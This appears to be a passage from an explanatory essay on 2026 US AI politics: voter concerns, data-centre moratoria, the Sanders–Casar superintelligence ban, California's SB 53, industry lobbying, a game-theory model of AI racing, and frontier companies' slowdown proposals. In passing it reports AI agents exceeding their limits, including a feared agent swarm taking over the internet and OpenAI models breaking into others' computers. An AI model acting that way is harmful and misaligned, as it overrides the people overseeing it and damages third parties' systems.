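The staff were mostly right about the election. About four in ten midterm voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that roughly four in ten voted partly to oppose President Trump. Worry about AI could still have influenced some of them, because someone who fears losing a job to AI may well answer "the economy".

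AI is not clearly a Democratic or Republican issue. In the Pew survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. A reporter interviewed in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* said it was hard to predict politicians' positions on AI from how liberal they were, unlike their positions on abortion or immigration. This leaves room for a cross-party alliance, but it also means that neither party has promised its voters a law.

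### Data centres moved faster

Local opposition to data centres turned into rules within about a year. Late in 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first member of Congress to support a moratorium on building them, and most Democrats asked about the idea rejected it. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026 candidates in both parties were proposing pauses in their states, and that New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres. A Fox News poll found that 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their community.

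Axios also asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders' call for AI company heads to stop building machines that humans can't control. None embraced it, and about half didn't respond. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising it, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?" Several others discussed electricity bills instead.

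The difference makes sense because a proposed data centre has an address, requires a planning decision and may affect the neighbours' electricity bills. Residents know which official to call, and that official can refuse permission without needing an agreement with China. But a company may train a dangerous model hundreds of kilometres away without anyone outside the company noticing.

Data centres also seem to have influenced how people voted. In Ohio, voters who opposed building data centres in their community backed Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate race, according to CBS News (2026). But Brown also led among people who thought the economy was doing badly, and an exit poll can't show which concern decided people's votes.

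For people worried about superintelligence, opposing data centres could be a useful first step or a distraction. Fewer data centres would mean less computing power for training AI, unless companies built them elsewhere. William Lawrence, the Democratic nominee for a House seat in Michigan, linked the issues by calling for a pause on both AI models and data centre construction. But a state government that wins lower electricity bills from the companies may consider the matter settled.

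### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The sponsors' summary, by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists its main provisions:

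- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has safety rules and a process for reviewing models
- powers for the agency to monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence
- up to 20 years in prison for people who break the bans, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
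- a US policy of seeking international agreements and using tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere

The last provision is a response to the objection that a national ban would give China the lead. It commits the United States to pursuing an agreement, but American law cannot make China accept one.

The definition of superintelligence is the bill's weakest point. It covers AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The term usually means something far more capable. A model that writes software, translates and answers medical questions as well as most people might already qualify, depending on what counts as a broad range and which humans a court uses for comparison. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

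One reason to draw the line early is that AI may become impossible to control soon after it reaches human level, and a ban that begins only when AI is far beyond that level would then come too late. The definition also includes any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what people fear. But because the law carries 20-year prison sentences, engineers need to be able to tell beforehand whether a system would be illegal.

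Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. It was still unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder rules, and Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

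It had not become law by early December. Bills that don't pass expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again in January 2027.

In November Casar named a narrower measure as a priority for the next Congress. It would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The ban would target one kind of research rather than a level of ability, and companies could keep selling chatbots and coding tools. It would also target the runaway loop of self-improvement that many forecasters fear most.

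It would still be hard to decide which uses of AI in AI research to ban. Engineers already use AI to write code and run experiments for the next model, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to such work. Banning all of it would be nearly as disruptive as a pause. If the ban covered only research done without any human involvement, a company might be able to comply by having a person approve each step without really checking it.

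### What California passed

California is an example of how much a worried legislature may have to give up to get a law. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after several large technology companies and investors campaigned against it. He objected that it focused on the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

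The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, tried again with a less demanding version. Newsom had asked a group of experts to recommend an approach, and their 2025 report emphasised transparency. The new bill, SB 53, followed that advice. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

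The law can't stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. Its fines are small for the companies it covers, which have annual revenues above $500 million. A company with exactly that revenue would take in $1 million in about 18 hours. But incident reports can give a later legislature evidence for a stricter law, and employees are more likely to speak up if they can't be fired for it.

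Factors other than argument helped SB 53 succeed. The veto of SB 1047 had shown which provisions companies would fight hardest, and some companies already published much of what the new law required. As with CFCs, a rule becomes easier to pass once an important producer is willing to accept it.

### Money against regulation

Industry opponents of state AI rules have tried to block them all at once. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large spending and tax bill. States that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

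The Senate's vote against the moratorium on state AI laws is good evidence that companies don't always get their way. State officials from both parties had lobbied against the moratorium, and senators were protecting their states' powers as well as the public. In December 2025, Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, so opponents of those laws could keep fighting them without winning in Congress.

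They also turned to elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, launched in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It argues that a patchwork of state laws would burden start-ups and help China, and it wants a single national framework. Small companies may struggle to follow dozens of different laws, and a national standard could be strict. But if companies succeed in blocking state laws and Congress passes no federal ones, they will face very few rules.

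The model was a fund set up by cryptocurrency companies, which spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown in the 2024 Senate race in Ohio. Brown lost, though he might have lost anyway, since Trump carried the state by about 11 points. Even so, other politicians could see the risk of opposing the industry. The advertisements did not have to mention cryptocurrency, and an AI fund can likewise attack a candidate over taxes or immigration without arguing about superintelligence. Brown's return to the Senate in 2026 shows that such a defeat need not be permanent.

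Supporters of regulation have money too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation was much less than Leading the Future had raised, and it means that part of the movement for regulation depends on a company that the regulations would cover.

In a poll of 2,257 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress, reported by Common Dreams, 81% of Democrats and independents and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy. A candidate might therefore gain votes by criticizing the industry's political spending, but voters would first need to know who paid for the advertisements.

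## Why developers who accept the danger keep building

An AI company can slow down without a law requiring it, but its leaders may accept the danger and still keep building because they expect a rival to continue if they stop. Katja Grace's 2022 essay on slowing AI includes a simple game for working out when that reasoning holds.

### A race that everyone can lose

Two developers each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A developer who builds loses 1 unit. If only one builds and the AI is safe, the builder takes 10 units from the other. But if at least one builds, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which each developer loses 10 units. Grace worked out the payoffs when *p* is 50%, and they can be calculated for any other value using the same rules.

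A developer who builds alone pays 1, loses 10 with probability *p*, and otherwise gains 10:

−1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 9 − 20*p*

If both developers build, neither takes anything from the other, so each has an expected payoff of −1 − 10*p*. If only one builds, the other is certain to lose 10, either in the catastrophe or to its rival. If neither builds, both get 0.

| Chance of catastrophe | Build alone | Both build | Hold back while the rival builds | Neither builds |
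|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | −2 | −10 | 0 |
| 60% | −3 | −7 | −10 | 0 |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | 0 |

If the rival holds back, building is better than holding back only if 9 − 20*p* is above 0, so *p* has to be below 45%. If the rival builds, building is better as long as −1 − 10*p* is above −10, so *p* has to be below 90%.

Below 45%, each developer builds regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. This is the prisoner's dilemma that AI companies say they face. Between 45% and 90%, each does best by copying the other, and above 90%, neither builds.

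These thresholds come from payoffs that Grace called "made up", so they are not comparable with a real estimate of the risk. Extinction is surely worse than losing ten times the cost of a project, and if a catastrophe means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. If safe AI also brings large benefits to everyone, the threshold rises again.

Neither change affects the upper threshold, because a developer who holds back while a rival builds will suffer the same catastrophe or enjoy the same shared benefits. So the size of the danger matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to start a race, but much less to one deciding whether to leave a race that will continue without it.

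### Persuading one developer out of two

If one developer thinks the chance of catastrophe is 60% and the other thinks it is 10%, the second will build whatever happens. The first expects to lose 10 by holding back and 7 by building, so it builds too. A campaign that persuaded the first developer of the danger would therefore not change what it does.

Persuading the second developer might not be enough either. Suppose both now put the chance of catastrophe at 60%, but neither is sure what the other will do. If *q* is the chance that the rival builds, a developer expects a payoff of −3 − 4*q* from building and −10*q* from holding back. These are equal when *q* is 0.5, so a developer who thinks the rival is more likely than not to build expects to do better by building. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, even a 20% chance that the rival will build is enough to make building the better choice.

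So two developers who both fear the technology can still race each other, because neither knows that the other has changed its mind. They need common knowledge of each other's views. One signatory of the AI employees' letter in July hoped it would help to establish that knowledge.

### More rivals, and more choices than yes or no

Real races have more than two developers, which makes restraint harder. A developer who puts the risk at 60% might have four rivals, each 80% likely to hold back. The chance that all four hold back is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Under the same payoffs, the developer should build, though it would have held back against only one of them.

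In the game, the danger is also the same whether one developer builds or two. If competition makes both careless, leaving the race reduces the danger, a benefit missing from the game. With a loss of 100 units from a catastrophe and a 10% risk when only the rival builds, a developer should stay out if joining would raise the risk above 18%.

Companies can also divide their effort between safety and speed. Grace included this choice in a fuller model, where some of each side's safety work also helps the other. One version seems to favor racing. In it, AI that doesn't share human aims has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed, so a developer who works only on safety has no chance of finishing first.

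Working only on safety is still the best choice in that version, because half of that work carries over to the rival, and making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe system. This result depends on the rival using the safety work. Grace thought these models "probably aren't very good", but better than the intuition that a race always calls for speed.

### Why Amodei builds

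Amodei's explanation of why Anthropic exists also relies on rivals copying safety work. In the November essay, he argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train and test their systems, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. If many companies can build powerful AI, it therefore matters a lot how they do it. A careful company that succeeds commercially can also lead its rivals to be more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

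He gives hiring as an example. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Amodei has personal reasons to want the benefits soon. In the September essay, he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself had survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Grace heard a starker reason from people who feared AI but didn't want to slow it down. They thought a delay could mean dying just before a technology arrived that would have let them live far longer.

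Grace objects that a careful developer achieves nothing by winning the race if it doesn't know how to make the system safe. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He already accepts that AI is dangerous, so evidence about whether safety methods work on the strongest systems is more likely to change his mind than another argument about the danger.

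### Nine hours on 12 September

On Saturday 12 September 2026, several of the people in this race told each other publicly that they wanted to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. in New York, and that an hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, at 7 p.m.

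Amodei gave two reasons for the timing. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of AI agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

He had not supported a slowdown in 2023, because he didn't see what researchers would do with the extra time. Studying the dangers of advanced AI with the models available then seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models behave in ways worth studying, and he thought spending an extra year or two on them could greatly reduce the risk.

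His plan had three steps, and only the first was something Anthropic would do alone:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, and check that it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He wrote that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
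3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

The main weakness of any agreement to hold back is that each company has to take the others' word that they are complying. The evaluators address this. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

Competition with China limits the second step. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead, or Chinese projects would overtake them. If that lead is less than a year, they can't gain the year or two he wants without China's agreement or a longer lead. The same day, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a block on selling the most advanced chips to China, which could extend the lead.

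The others set their own conditions or left the terms open. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman, too, promised to admit independent evaluators. He also said that pacing meant making progress "slower than it otherwise could be", not stopping it. Hassabis agreed with the direction but said the details "need working through". Musk made no commitment in his three-word statement, and Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

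Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, and ABC News describes his view of AI's future as more optimistic. He resembles the developer who puts the risk at 10%. As long as the other developers expect Meta to continue at full speed, their agreement with each other gives them less reason to hold back, especially if they think Meta could catch up.

### A pact at the White House

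The companies' next joint commitment was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. The name is confusing because President Trump had decided that the government should call all AI "Super Intelligence". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties that would make it legally binding and leaves the companies to police themselves.

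The accord included both Meta and the companies that wanted a slowdown, but they agreed on checks, not on the speed of development. Basu sums up the terms as a promise to press ahead and sound optimistic. Amodei said the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

OpenAI announced new products the same day, including a personal assistant designed to act more independently. According to Basu, while Altman was speaking, the New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff. Months later, OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

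### Two proposals in November

At the end of November, Amodei outlined what a law might contain. Companies would have to assess risks, let outsiders test their models and let evaluators work inside the company. His outline also included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a wider effort to control the pace of frontier AI development. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an Axios column, he suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, and that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

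A hypothetical company that produces a much stronger model every 180 days would take 240 to 270 days with such a wait, slowing its progress to between 67% and 75% of the earlier rate. If its pace had previously doubled, as METR estimated for Anthropic, it would still be advancing 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as before the doubling. These figures probably overstate the slowdown, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait.

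Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's proposal on 30 November. The Next Web reported that they wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

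Anthropic replied within a week. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at acting in the world without making it better at predicting text.

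The exchange is more specific than anything the two companies said in September. If they can't agree on a measure, neither can tell whether the other has reached a limit. If the measure is easy to game, a company could appear to hold back while it kept developing its AI.

The proposals had little support in Washington. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules it must follow to its own advantage. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic. Even before this, Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, had reported in October that lawmakers and the White House increasingly saw the industry's leaders as a political liability.

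### What the companies did

On 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's call, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for the other version, Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the same month. In August it had said it would slow Astra's development because of cybersecurity concerns.

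These releases don't show that anyone broke a promise. Amodei had written that pacing would not mean stopping training or technical progress, and that progress would "still seem fast". Anthropic also restricted Mythos, which suggests some caution about who uses a finished model, but not about how quickly the company develops the next one.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is more informative, because it concerns the pace itself. The estimate is for October 2026, the month after Amodei called for a slowdown. A month is too short for a change of policy to have much effect, and nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved otherwise, but there is no sign in the estimate that the company had slowed down.

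Some of the promised checks did begin. Amodei reported in November that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He also welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, a small step towards the international part of his plan. Neither slows development by itself, but a slowdown would need both inspectors and a way of talking to China.

### Whether they mean it

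The simplest explanation for the leaders' behaviour is that they are sincere. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes the Axios columnists VandeHei and Allen as saying that the builders "don't trust themselves, or each other" in an unregulated race. In Grace's game, someone who puts the risk at 25% expects to lose 3.5 units if both sides build, 10 if they alone hold back, and nothing if neither builds. Such a person would keep building while asking the government to stop everyone, and the request could be sincere.

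The best evidence that the leaders are sincere is what they gave up. Altman postponed OpenAI's public share sale, which investors had hoped would be very large, until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the delay did not leave it short of money for new models.

Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the draft prospectus for its share sale, which also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. As evidence that the company accepts the danger, the warning is weaker than it looks, because companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks and can face lawsuits if they don't.

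Others think the leaders are protecting their businesses. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and had just made a profit in two consecutive quarters when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

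The timing gives this view some support. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and legislators were urging the Speaker of the House to keep members in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Sanders had already announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, a much stricter measure than a 60-day wait.

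Sacks went further and suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). That is harder to believe, because Amodei had been working on AI risk since 2016 and the summer's warnings came from more than one company.

The proposals don't all favour the leader either. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company proportionally more, so requiring them could protect Anthropic from newcomers. But a compulsory wait between models would hold back the company in front and give the others time to catch up. Musk and Altman may have had that in mind when they agreed with Amodei.

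The danger could also be real even if the companies are acting out of self-interest. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. A reader who suspects the companies' motives could reasonably conclude that the government should adopt stricter rules than the companies propose.

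The leaders may also be willing to slow down, but only once a law binds everyone. Amodei's second step depends on government help, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported three days after his essay that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. This explanation fits what the companies did better than the idea that they were about to slow down anyway. But the lack of a law doesn't excuse everything they did. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had said that it supported working with other frontier companies with or without the government, and its executives didn't need a law to listen to their own staff's safety warnings.

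On the night of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know it had been "just another bid for regulatory capture". Neither company visibly slowed down. But a sincere leader who expected rivals to carry on would also have refused, so we can't tell from the refusal whether a leader was sincere or cynical.

A conditional promise would be a better test. A company could publish a specific limit, commit to observing it once named rivals did the same, and let the embedded evaluators check that it complied. The company would give up almost nothing if the rivals refused, so a leader who truly wants a joint slowdown has little reason not to make such a promise. Michaël Trazzi asked Hassabis for roughly this during the 2025 hunger strike. OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits comes close, but by early December the companies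 had not agreed on what to measure.
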